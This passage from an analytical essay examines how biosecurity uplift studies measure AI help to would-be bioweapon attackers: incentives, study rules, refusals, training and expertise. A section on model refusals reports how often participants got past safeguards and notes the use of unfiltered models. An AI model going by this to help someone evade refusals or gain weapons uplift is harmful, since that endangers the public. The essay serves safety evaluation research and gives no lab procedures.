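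None of the six main uplift studies randomly varied pay, so the best evidence on what a bonus would do comes from other kinds of experiments. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments with no, low or high pay for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, but pay often improved performance on judgement tasks in which extra effort leads to better answers.

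Camerer and Hogarth explain this by comparing a person to a factory, whose output depends on labour and capital. Labour is the person's effort, and capital is the knowledge and skill they bring to the task. Pay can increase effort, but it can't quickly increase skill. If people lack the skill a task needs, offering them more money makes them try harder but still fail.

Meta-analyses have found a similar difference between quantity and quality. *Are Financial Incentives Related to Performance?* (Jenkins, Mitra and colleagues, 1998) combined 39 studies and found a correlation of 0.34 between financial incentives and the quantity of work people produced, but no relationship with its quality. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) covered 40 years of research and found that incentives predicted quantity better than interest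 in the task itself did, but interest predicted quality better.

Higher pay does not always improve performance. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) paid Israeli students a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received only the fee answered 28 correctly on average. Those who also earned one shekel per correct answer averaged about 35, and those who earned three shekels averaged 34. Students who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, fewer than those who received only the fee.

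Much larger payments don't help much either. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for well-known reasoning errors and offered some of them more than a month's income for correct answers. These students took 40% longer to respond but did only slightly better or no better at all.

A success bonus would probably have helped participants in the Active Site trial more with growing cells than with assembling DNA. Growing cells takes care and repetition, so more effort would probably have raised the success rate. To assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents from a long list, and extra effort would probably have helped less with that.

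Extra effort could also affect uplift differently on these tasks. AI users needed fewer attempts to grow cells, so control participants willing to make more attempts might have closed part of the gap. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants with more at stake might have checked them and asked again, which would have made the AI more useful.

People correct only the mistakes they suspect, so a bonus gives someone who already feels certain no reason to check their answer again. When participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were 100% confident, their answers scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it.

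### Bonuses, contests and selection

Critics who worry that volunteers lack an attacker's drive often suggest a large bonus for success. This would be cheap because few people would earn it. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. Paying $10,000 to each of the nine people who completed the core tasks would have added $90,000, less than 5% of that cost.

Because few participants succeed, a bonus for success costs a study little on average but also gives participants little incentive. With a 6% chance of success, a $10,000 bonus is worth an average of $600 to a participant, or about $4 for each of the 156 hours. A $1,000 bonus is worth about 40 cents an hour. Participants may overrate their chances at the start, as the experts did, but they would lose that optimism as their attempts failed, which is when an attacker's motivation matters most.

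Smaller payments for each completed step would keep a reward within reach. Active Site has moved towards larger and more varied bonuses, whatever they reward. Its *Summer Humanities Fellow* advertises a 2026 project on how people with little biology experience teach themselves laboratory techniques. The project pays $26.25 an hour, or about $4,200 over eight weeks, with potential bonuses of $230 to $2,400. The largest bonus would increase that pay by more than half.

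Another option is a contest with prizes for the best performers, which can motivate people even if nobody finishes the task. But it would mainly motivate those near the top, and would give people who fall behind a reason to stop trying.

Researchers could also select for persistence instead of paying for it. Some drug trials begin with a run-in period, in which everyone follows the study routine and researchers then randomise only those who stick to it. Two people in the AI arm of the Active Site trial withdrew within 48 hours, and a week-long run-in would have removed them before assignment. A longer and duller run-in would leave participants more like determined attackers. The result would then apply only to persistent people, which is an advantage if they are the target population.

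Large rewards can also encourage cheating. Someone who could earn $10,000 by succeeding as a novice has a reason to hide a year of laboratory work, and studies usually rely on what applicants report about themselves. Hidden experience would raise the success rate in both arms. Control participants would also have more reason to use a chatbot at home.

Researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 people online for a trial of how pay affects secret AI use (American Economic Association RCT Registry, 2026). The trial randomly varies base pay, bonuses, the tools that discourage AI use and the penalties for it. The tasks include probability puzzles and summaries, and everyone is supposed to work without AI, so the trial won't measure uplift. But it may show how much a bonus increases rule-breaking.

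A direct test of whether a bonus changes uplift would randomly assign both AI access and the bonus, making four groups. Detecting a change in uplift of a given size takes about four times as many participants as detecting uplift of that size. A trial modelled on Active Site's would need around 600 participants.

### What ethics boards allow

Research with human participants usually needs approval from an ethics board, and American rules require researchers to minimise "coercion or undue influence" when they ask for consent. The concern about large payments is undue influence, because the money may lead people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse or to hide facts that would exclude them from the study. Critics often call high pay coercive, although coercion involves a threat.

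Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for clinical trials, researchers may offer a small completion bonus but should not make the whole payment depend on finishing. Mercor's advert roughly fits this guidance, with a bonus of 20% of the total. Hong and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had already spent.

A board might accept a larger bonus for success, because these studies use harmless materials and the physical risk is low. Some evidence also suggests that general fears about high pay are exaggerated. Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, randomly offered patients up to $500 to join two real clinical trials and found no sign of undue influence. The more specific risk with a laboratory bonus is that somebody close to winning it might skip a safety step or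 keep quiet about a spill.

Even a generous bonus attracts people who want money. They are a reasonable match for an extortionist, but a poor one for somebody like Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, who believed he had to bring about the end of the world. Participants can also quit more easily than many attackers could. They must be free to leave a study at any time, whereas members of Aum's inner circle had already committed murders together, which put pressure on them to continue that no ethics board would let researchers reproduce.

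### Participants may be more diligent than attackers

Many attackers probably try less hard than study participants, although these proposals assume the opposite. In its advert for the Active Site trial, Mercor asked for a grade average above 3.5 (out of 4) and no disciplinary record or convictions. Participants had a fixed timetable and a weekly wage, and safety officers were present throughout, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. Somebody working alone and in secret has none of this to keep them going.

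Criminology gives some support to this view. *The Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime* (Pratt and Cullen, 2000) pooled earlier studies and found that people with low self-control were consistently more likely to offend. The bioterrorism record also contains far more threats and hoaxes than serious attempts.

People who spend months on a weapon are more persistent than typical offenders, because those who give up easily have already dropped out. Whether students are too diligent or not diligent enough to represent attackers therefore depends on whether the threat model covers everyone who might try or only those who persist.

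Studies of diligent students could understate uplift for the half-hearted majority of would-be attackers. In the Active Site trial, a larger share of the AI arm started the tasks, even though most people in both arms came to nearly every session. Getting started may be the main obstacle for somebody with no timetable or wage, so a model that makes the first steps easier could matter more to them. Some people who only talk about an attack would then attempt one, though the historical record suggests that most of them would still fail.

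## Acting as an attacker under study rules

Anyone preparing a real attack takes risks that study participants don't. They may have to buy materials from suppliers who could report them, hide the work from family and neighbours, and live with the possibility of arrest. Participants in an uplift study know that the work is legal and safe and that staff are watching, so even those who plan an attack on paper have nothing to hide. In OpenAI's study, for example, the biologists worked at a secure site where staff watched their screens and took away their phones. This kept dangerous information from leaking and posed no risk to the participants.

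### What the studies removed

The Active Site trial provided the materials as well as the laboratory. Participants had to choose the right items from a list but didn't have to buy them or persuade a supplier to sell them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project without more expertise or resources.

The trial also separated steps that depend on one another in a real project. The virus task came with ready-made DNA, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA could still attempt it. Separating the steps was a safety measure, and OpenAI took a similar one by basing each of its five written tasks on a different process and biological agent. Separate tasks make participants look more able than an attacker, whose early mistakes would spoil later steps. But an attacker who works on one agent for months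 can reuse what they learn, which participants mostly can't.

Leaving a step out of a study can change the measured uplift as well as the success rate. Suppose 10% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm complete the laboratory work, but only one attacker in five could obtain a laboratory and materials. If AI doesn't change that share, and the attackers who obtain a laboratory are no more skilled than the rest, the success rates for the whole project are 2% and 4%. The difference falls from 10 percentage points to 2, while the risk ratio stays at 2. If AI also doubles the share of attackers who obtain a laboratory, the rates are 2% and 8%, a difference of 6 points and a ratio of 4. The study would then have overstated uplift in percentage points and understated it as a ratio.

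Nobody in the six main studies had to actually obtain anything, so these studies can't show which case is closer to the truth. The omission could matter, because OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise is more likely to hold attackers back.

Researchers also decide for participants what needs doing. Active Site gave people five tasks and told them what would count as success, whereas an attacker has to work out the steps alone. A chatbot might be good at planning a project, so by doing the planning for both arms, Active Site may have removed some of the help that AI could give.

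### What the studies forbade

Other rules make participants look less able than an attacker. In the Active Site trial, which also banned study at home, people could read discussion forums but not post on them, and software blocked email and messaging. Staff gave no technical guidance, whereas an attacker could take a course or ask a friend who works in a laboratory.

The ban on asking people probably increased measured uplift. A beginner whose cells are dying needs an answer about those particular cells. Participants in the AI arm could upload a photograph and ask, while those in the control arm had to find a web page or video about a similar problem. Letting participants show the cells to a technician would probably have helped the control arm more, because they had no other way to get an answer about their own cells.

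Hong and colleagues introduced the ban to simulate a novice who learns without outside help. That is realistic for an attacker who works alone and confides in no one, but not for one who has a knowledgeable friend or a laboratory job.

The table sorts the main conditions by their likely effects. A result can be too high for one kind of attacker and about right for another.

| Study condition | Participants' success compared with an attacker's | Likely error in measured uplift |
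|---|---|---|
| Free, equipped laboratory | Higher | Ratio too low if AI would also help people set up a laboratory |
| Harmless materials, safety staff | Higher | Probably small |
| Separate tasks with stated goals | Mostly higher | Too low if AI would also help people plan |
| No need for secrecy | Higher | Too high if attackers would be wary of using AI |
| No help from other people | Lower | Too high for attackers who could ask somebody |
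| No study after hours | Lower | Unclear |
| Models without safety filters | Higher in the AI arm only | Too high for attackers whose model refuses |
| Models that refuse, in a short session | Lower in the AI arm only | Too low for attackers with more time |

### Pretending to be at risk

Computer security researchers have tested whether people behave differently when they only pretend to be at risk. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 people around Harvard University who were customers of the same bank. They asked them to look up simple facts on the bank's website, such as the date of their last statement. They assigned 28 people to use their own accounts and 39 to play a doctor and use test accounts. Of those 39, 20 also read that the doctor worried about password security.

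As people logged in, software on the laptop displayed increasingly obvious signs that the site might be a fake. It removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, then the personal picture that helps customers recognise the bank's real site, and finally it replaced the password page with a full-page warning. (The connection was secure throughout.) Schechter and colleagues recorded who entered a password anyway, and counted only people whose behaviour they could verify:

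| Sign of danger | Own account | Playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| No signs of encryption | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Personal picture missing | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |

Role-players ignored significantly more of the signs before they stopped (p = 0.037). The evidence is not strong, because the difference was no longer significant when Schechter and colleagues left out the role-players who had read about the doctor's worries. They also excluded three own-account customers who said they had entered their passwords at the warning page, although the software had no record of it. Counting all three as having done so would raise the own-account figure to 44%, still well below the role-players' 63%.

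A few of the people playing the doctor also forgot their instructions and logged in to their own bank accounts.

Patrick (2007) argued in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* that even the customers who used their own accounts were less careful than they would have been at home, because they wanted to please the researchers, finish the tasks and obey people who seemed to be in charge. Some cautious people had also excluded themselves, including three who refused to sign the consent form. Patrick suspected that five others who said they had forgotten their login details were really worried about privacy, but a colleague of one of the researchers replied that people forget passwords all the time.

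If Patrick is right, the true effect of risk is larger than the gap in the table. Uplift studies have the same problem, because their participants also want to finish the tasks researchers give them. In the AI arm, they may also feel that the researchers expect them to use the model.

### Pretending that the work is real

Pretence seems to matter less when the result depends mainly on skill. Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues have studied how programmers store passwords, which should be scrambled so that someone who steals the database can't easily recover them. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) describes a study of 20 computer science students who wrote registration software for an imaginary university social network. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* extended the study to 40 students.

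The researchers told half of the 40 students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. Of the 20 who were told, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. Only two of the other 20 tried, and neither succeeded. But 15 of the 28 students who didn't store the passwords securely said they would have done so for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that claim by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance programmers online. A freelancer in a pilot had mistaken the university network for coursework, so the researchers invented a company that ran a site for sharing sports photographs. Only one person in the main study said they had suspected it was research, and the researchers excluded that person from the statistical analysis.

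The freelancers' solutions were about as good as the students'. According to a news article, *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, 17 freelancers provided secure code and 25 did not. Explicitly asking for security again made a significant difference. Some freelancers said afterwards that they would have stored the passwords securely without being asked, although their first submissions were insecure. Asking study participants what they would do in a real situation is therefore a poor way to find out.

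The group then repeated the freelancer study without the deception. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that openly announcing the research made no significant difference. The group also tested company programmers, who knew they were in a study. These programmers produced more secure solutions than the students or freelancers, but their results also depended on whether the instructions mentioned security. Every group for which the comparison was possible did better with a software framework that had secure storage built in. Naiakshina and colleagues conclude that researchers can use students to compare conditions, but not to estimate how well professionals perform.

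This is encouraging for uplift studies, because they compare conditions. A student who has learned to grow cells for a study could probably grow them for a worse purpose. But the password studies showed only that an effect had the same direction in different groups. They didn't show that it had the same size, which a company needs to know when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The freelancers also had no reason to hide what they were doing, so these studies can't show how secrecy would affect an attacker's work.

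The programmers' results also support the earlier concern about stated goals. One added instruction raised the number of successful students from none to 12 out of 20, probably because many of those who didn't receive it hadn't thought of security as part of the job. Researchers who tell novices which laboratory steps to complete may give them a similar advantage over an attacker who doesn't know which steps matter.

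### When the model refuses to help

AI companies train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, and many also use separate filters. Active Site gave participants models without safety filters. This suits a trial that aims to measure what the models can do, but the result may overstate the help available to an attacker who has only the public version.

In OpenAI's study, the students lost time to refusals because only the biologists had the unrestricted version of GPT-4. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for refusals instead, the gap was much smaller, with refusals affecting 28 of the students' answers and 17 of the biologists'. Both counts include some technical errors, so it is hard to say how much the refusals lowered the students' scores.

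Participants in the 2026 study seem to have had much less trouble. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. In the abstract, they write that most participants "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim, because some may have had trouble without mentioning it. The researchers also used language models to classify much of what participants had written, and those models may have missed some complaints.

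The 89.6% figure is also hard to interpret because it isn't clear how many people it describes. The study had 57 participants, but another percentage in the same passage, 83.1%, can't be a share of 57 or fewer people. All five main percentages there fit a total of 77, which would make 89.6% equal to 69 of 77. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues counted participants more than once if they did more than one task.

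Even if nine in ten participants had no trouble, a typical attacker might have more trouble, because some participants were experienced testers of language models. Many of the questions also came from general biology tests, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request for help with an attack. The result therefore doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use "in realistic situations".

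A refusal delays a study participant by a few minutes, but an attacker may also take it as a sign that the company has noticed them. Some attackers would stop using the model and get less uplift than the study measured. Others would keep trying, and over several months the refusals would do little to slow them down.

### Would fear of detection change the result?

Software on the Active Site participants' computers recorded their searches, conversations with the models and screen activity. The participants had no reason to mind, but an attacker might worry that any question to a chatbot could later be used as evidence. Someone that cautious might avoid AI, or ask less direct questions and get less useful answers. Measured uplift would then be higher than the uplift such an attacker would get.

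Fear of being caught could also make AI more useful to an attacker. Asking a colleague or former teacher about a dangerous organism is risky because that person may call the police. Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy isolated scientists from one another even in state programmes. An attacker who trusts a chatbot more than people would lose less through secrecy than one without AI, who would have nobody to ask. Studies that let participants work openly would then understate uplift, although Active Site's ban on outside help already imposed some of this isolation on the control arm.

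Which effect is larger probably depends on the attacker. Real risk made the bank customers more careful, but more than a third of those whose own accounts seemed to be in danger still ignored the warning page. Some attackers have been careless too. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, let a foul smell escape from one of its buildings, and neighbours complained.

Researchers could try to simulate the fear of detection by fining participants whose behaviour looks suspicious. However, there is good reason not to run such a study, because it would train people to hide dangerous work and its results could help attackers.

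A safer substitute is to have security specialists score written plans, as RAND did. They can spot a plan that would attract attention, but they can't tell whether the people who wrote a careful plan would stick to it. Among the bank customers who played the doctor, 71% of those who had read that he worried about security entered the password at the warning page, compared with 56% of those who hadn't. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the description made participants more careful. Describing an imaginary attacker's fears to participants in an uplift study may have just as little effect.

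## Scientific training and teamwork

Most uplift studies don't include people with an attacker's scientific training, although they could. How much this matters depends on whether a model helps trained people more or less than beginners.

Training helps people question a model and catch its errors, but it also leaves them with less to gain. A simplified example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a project depends on ten decisions and a single wrong one ruins it. Working without a model, a person makes each decision correctly with probability p. With a model, they ask about every decision. The model answers correctly with probability m. When it is wrong, the person notices with probability d and relies on their own judgement instead. The chance of getting one decision right is then

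q = m + (1 − m) × d × p

and the chance of finishing the project is q^10. The table uses invented values for three people and a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Person | Right without AI (p) | Notices the model's errors (d) | Finishes without AI | Finishes with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 12% | 12 points | About 125 |
| Biology graduate | 70% | 40% | 3% | 21% | 18 points | 7.5 |
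| Specialist | 95% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.2 |

The graduate gains the most in percentage points, because they know enough to catch some errors but still need help with many decisions. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the beginner gains 61 points, the graduate 66 and the specialist 33. The beginner gains less than the specialist from the weaker model but almost twice as much from the stronger one. Results from GPT-4 are therefore a poor guide to who gains more from a model released in 2026.

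A model can even make a very good specialist less likely to succeed. A specialist who makes 99% of decisions correctly without help finishes the project 90% of the time. If they consult the 80%-accurate model and notice nine in ten of its errors, they accept a wrong answer on 2% of decisions and finish only 80% of the time. A real specialist would probably stop consulting it. The example also assumes that the model is equally accurate for everyone. If better questions get better answers, trained people gain more than the table shows.

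A study of beginners using the weaker model would therefore understate both trained people's uplift in percentage points. With the stronger model, it would overstate the specialist's uplift and slightly understate the graduate's.

### Comparisons within the early studies

The experts in OpenAI's study gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but only the experts had the version that didn't refuse. OpenAI read ten responses from each group and noticed that the experts asked more detailed questions, which fits the idea that training helps people use a model.

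The unrestricted version also differed in ways that had little to do with refusals. It wrote longer lists (18 items instead of 10 in one example) and gave more statistics and sources, some of them made up. Longer answers could have raised the experts' completeness scores regardless of what they asked. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

As a security precaution, OpenAI gave the unrestricted version of its model only to experts it had vetted, which made the comparison unreliable. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta avoided this problem by comparing both its less and its more experienced pairs with similar pairs who had only the internet, and found no significant uplift for either. However, even the more experienced participants were only moderately trained and had far less expertise than biologists with doctorates.

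In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues formally tested whether the effect of AI on the task of growing cells varied with participants' earlier biology experience, and found no significant difference (P = 0.27).

The test had little chance of finding a difference. On a 30-point questionnaire about biology experience, 84% of participants scored 10 or less. About 24 people scored higher, roughly a dozen in each arm, and none could have had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Even if AI had raised this group's success rate from 55% to 85%, a comparison this small would detect the gain less than half the time. Showing that their gain differed from everyone else's would be even harder.

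Earlier experience of biology didn't predict success in the control arm either. Half the participants came from biological subjects, so this suggests that lectures and short practicals do little to prepare people for growing cells. Training would probably have to include something closer to a year of laboratory work to make a clear difference.

General ability did matter. Participants with stronger nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells in both arms, and the odds ratios were almost the same (1.95 and 1.84). The link was significant in the control arm but not in the AI arm (P = 0.075), but this is not good evidence that AI replaces ability, because a direct test found no significant difference between the arms (P = 0.90).

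### Trials with trained biologists

Much of the newer evidence on trained people comes from system cards, the safety reports that AI developers publish with their models. Anthropic described two trials in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a team exercise on plant disease in its June card for Claude Mythos 5, and another in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model and task | Participants and time | Comparison | Result |
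|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, protocol for making a virus | 12 biologists with doctoral-level training, 16 hours | 6 with only the internet; 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 | Significantly better protocols than with the internet alone |
| Mythos Preview, attack scenario | 10 biologists with doctoral-level training, up to 16 hours | No control group described | No plan both much improved by the model and likely to succeed |
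| Mythos 5, plant disease | Teams of two, 2 days | Specialists and generalists, apparently all with the model | Generalists did better overall |
| Mythos 5.1, plant disease | 9 people in 5 teams | Specialists and generalists, apparently all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead |

Only the first of these exercises measured uplift relative to internet access. The biologists had no background in weapons or defence work. Graders marked their written protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people with the older Opus 4.6. Even the best protocols contained two critical errors, so none would have worked as written.

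With only 12 people in one group and six in the other, the averages must differ by about one standard deviation to be significant in a standard two-sided test. A trial that small can detect only large effects, and it tends to exaggerate those it finds. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned people to the groups at random. It also reports an earlier trial with ten people using the still older Opus 4.5 and 11 in a control group. The Opus 4.5 users made an average of 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 users, but they had four days instead of three, so the difference may come from the conditions, the people or chance.

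Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors in five further attempts without a human but with additional tools. The biologists who used the model did no better, so they probably added little to the written protocol and missed many of its mistakes. Students might therefore have done nearly as well with the same model, but the trial included none. Students and biologists could still perform differently in the laboratory when carrying out the protocol.

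Gupta and colleagues criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for relying on expert testers' qualitative judgements, without control groups or random assignment. The criticism applies to most of the exercises in the table, but the virus protocol trial did have a control group. The controlled results for biologists with doctorates come mostly from companies, and no government institute appears to have published a comparable trial. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of trained people working in a laboratory.

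### What specialists notice

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists independently concluded that the model helped users most in the areas they knew least about.

If they are right, beginners should gain more than experts. But one specialist warned that people may find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field. Someone who misses a model's mistakes will overrate its help, so we would expect models to seem most helpful to beginners whether or not they are.

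Testing of Mythos 5.1 somewhat supports the warning. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also sometimes misreported the findings of published papers, a mistake that only someone familiar with the field is likely to spot. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

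By contrast, specialists had no consistent advantage in the plant disease exercises. In June, pairs of biologists with general doctorates outperformed pairs with specialists in the field. Anthropic took this as a sign that generalists using the model could replace world-leading specialists on at least some tasks. In September, the two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a submission.

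These results show that generalists and specialists performed similarly with the model. They don't show that the model closed a gap between them, because no team seems to have done the task without it. Seven of the nine participants in September said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they hadn't tried it that way. In June, graders estimated that the output of two people over two days represented 40 to 95 working days. If they meant one person's working days, their estimate implies that the teams worked 10 to 24 times faster than usual. Only a comparison with a team without the model could have confirmed that speedup, and nobody tested whether the designs would work.

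The generalists also had doctorates, so their success implies that a microbiologist can move into an unfamiliar specialism with a model's help, but not that a student could. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist failed to make such a move when he worked with bacteria.

### Why trials of experts are rare

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, writes for METR that teams of experts designing something new will be much harder to study because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success at novel work is harder to define, and research with dangerous applications needs more oversight. He thinks these problems are solvable and wants researchers to start testing study designs now.

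Recruitment limits the size of a trial. Active Site found 153 people who could spend eight weeks in a laboratory, whereas the largest group of biologists in Anthropic's virus protocol trial had 12 people for 16 hours. Experienced scientists have jobs, and very few may know a given specialism. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in Anthropic's human testing, with only three for chemical weapons. Its reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the specialised expertise behind a novel weapon, but they want more experts and independent checks.

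Graders can compare a protocol for a known virus with a published method, but they have no such reference for a new design, and building it to test it could be dangerous. Researchers therefore have to rely on expert opinion, which may vary between graders. Graders may also overrate a model that writes confident, detailed plans.

Trials also spread dangerous knowledge. OpenAI says it considered this when it chose its sample size, because every repetition of a study exposes another group of people to information about biological threats. The same concern would discourage larger samples, even though they would give more precise results. Teaching a trained biologist the missing piece of a dangerous procedure is presumably riskier than teaching it to a student who couldn't use it.

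The difficulties Righetti describes apply mainly to novel and dangerous work. A trial in which laboratory technicians or biology graduates attempted harmless tasks like Active Site's would need no new definition of success and would create little extra hazard. But trained people might pass the easy tasks with or without AI, so researchers could choose unfamiliar techniques, or measure how long people take and how many attempts they need.

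### Working alone or in teams

RAND and Meta tested teams, while OpenAI and both laboratory trials tested people who worked alone. OpenAI lists the lack of teams as a limitation because groups have carried out some past attacks. It chose individuals because they have also carried out attacks and can be hard to identify.

It isn't clear whether a model helps individuals or teams more. A model may substitute for the colleagues that a person working alone lacks. In that case, a team that already has a biologist, an engineer and a planner would gain less, and a study of individuals would overstate the team's uplift. But team members can also divide the work and check the model's answers. Suppose that two of the biology graduates in the earlier example each notice 40% of the model's errors. If they notice them independently, at least one catches 64%, and their chance of finishing with the 80%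 model rises from 21% to 31%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because two people with the same education tend to miss the same errors. A team with mixed training might do better.

RAND's mixed red cells come closest to testing whether teamwork helps people use a model, but those with chatbots didn't write significantly better plans (p = 0.64, according to Gupta and colleagues). The study had only 12 plans and used 2023 chatbots, so it is weak evidence that teamwork doesn't help.

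None of these studies randomly assigned people to work alone or together on the same task, and their results don't show how often one team member caught a model's mistake that another had accepted. Groups plausibly check a model better than individuals do, but the evidence is indirect. The main evidence is Anthropic's observation that knowledgeable users catch more errors, which suggests that one such person could catch errors for a whole team.

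Testing teams requires more participants because each team counts as one observation. If Active Site had put its 153 participants into pairs, it would have had about 38 pairs in each arm, in a trial that already had too few successes. For a fair baseline, researchers would also need to compare each pair with two people working separately. If one person has a 5% chance of success, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one of two people working separately succeeds, so cooperation helps only if a pair does better than that.

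## Skill in using AI models

People also differ in how well they can get help from a model, whatever their scientific training. Researchers call this skill elicitation, and it includes prompting a model well, checking its answers, combining several models and giving them tools. An uplift study measures a model together with its user, so if the AI arm does no better than the control arm, the model may have had little to offer, or the participants may not have known how to get useful help from it. METR makes this point about the Active Site trial, and adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

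An attacker with months to spare could practise using a model and use tools that other people build around it, which may take months to appear after its release. A study of people with little practice would understate uplift for this attacker, but it may be about right for somebody who asks a chatbot a few questions and gives up.

### Training and earlier experience

OpenAI trained all its participants before they started. They learned to ask a model to show its work step by step, ask it for evidence, and tell it to admit when it was unsure. The session also covered common failures, such as invented facts, and gave participants time to try the models and ask staff questions.

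The Active Site trial gave participants four hours of training, mostly self-paced exercises on using features such as image analysis and document reading, and on reducing made-up answers. Hong and colleagues used examples close to biology but unrelated to the trial's tasks, presumably to avoid teaching participants the tasks.

Both studies trained the control arm too. This kept the arms alike, but neither study can show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. Four hours of training is very little compared with the 156 hours that participants then had in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials.

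If skill with AI models matters a lot, people with more experience using them should get more help from them. The two studies found little evidence of this. In OpenAI's study, about half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the biologists did. OpenAI found no effect of earlier use on accuracy, but only 25 students and 25 biologists had GPT-4, so the study could have missed a large effect.

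The Active Site data are more informative. Hong and colleagues asked participants about their earlier experience with language models and compared it with their success at growing cells. In the control arm, participants one standard deviation above average in experience (more experienced than about five people in six) had 1.35 times the odds of success of an average participant. In the AI arm, they had 0.78 times the odds. Neither figure differs significantly from 1, but one would expect the opposite pattern if inexperience had kept people from using the models well.

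The ratio of those two figures is 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.16. The data therefore suggest that each extra standard deviation of experience does not make AI much more useful, at least for this task. However, four hours of training may have reduced some differences between participants, and people may judge their own experience badly. In a baseline survey at the fifth session, participants in both arms rated language models 3.8 out of 5 on average for ease of use, so most seem to have felt able to use them from early on.

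### What heavy users gained

Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session, and roughly 850 each over the whole trial. They spent more time with the models than on any single website and searched the internet less than the control arm did.

Individual use varied widely around the average. In the eight-week study by Hong and colleagues, some people used almost no tokens, the pieces of words that models process, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million, equivalent to about a million English words. In OpenAI's study, a few people in the AI arm never used the model and a few others used nothing else. OpenAI notes that this could make its results understate what GPT-4 can do, but that real attackers might also wrongly dismiss a model as useless.

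Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models. Some of these participants may have uploaded images to Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use, but the Claude data didn't include uploaded files. Any who uploaded no images at all may have missed useful help, because growing cells depends partly on judging by eye whether they are healthy.

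Participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful. The table shows how the chance of growing cells changed with AI use, starting from the AI arm's average success rate of 69%. The percentages are converted from the odds ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Success rate rises or falls to | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
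| Tokens per session | 1.39 (0.71 to 2.73) | 75% | 61% to 86% |
| Images uploaded | 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) | 68% | 57% to 77% |

Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to more success. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the ranges are wide enough to include a substantial benefit from more use. The analysis also covers only one task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones.

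The direction of causation is also unclear. Someone whose cells keep dying will ask more questions than someone whose cells are thriving, which would hide any benefit from asking. The number of tokens also doesn't measure the quality of the questions. A person who uploads one clear photograph and describes what they did may learn more than a person who sends 50 vague messages. The data are therefore evidence against the claim that people only needed to use the models more, but they don't show whether people needed to use them better.

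Participants' loss of confidence in the models between the second and eighth weeks could likewise have come from asking poor questions and getting poor answers. Hong and colleagues attribute it to limitations of the models because frustration and effort were similar in both arms, but that similarity doesn't rule out poor questions.

### Models alone against people who use them

Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they gave some of the same questions to models without a human. The people in their AI arm often did worse than the models they were using:

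| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
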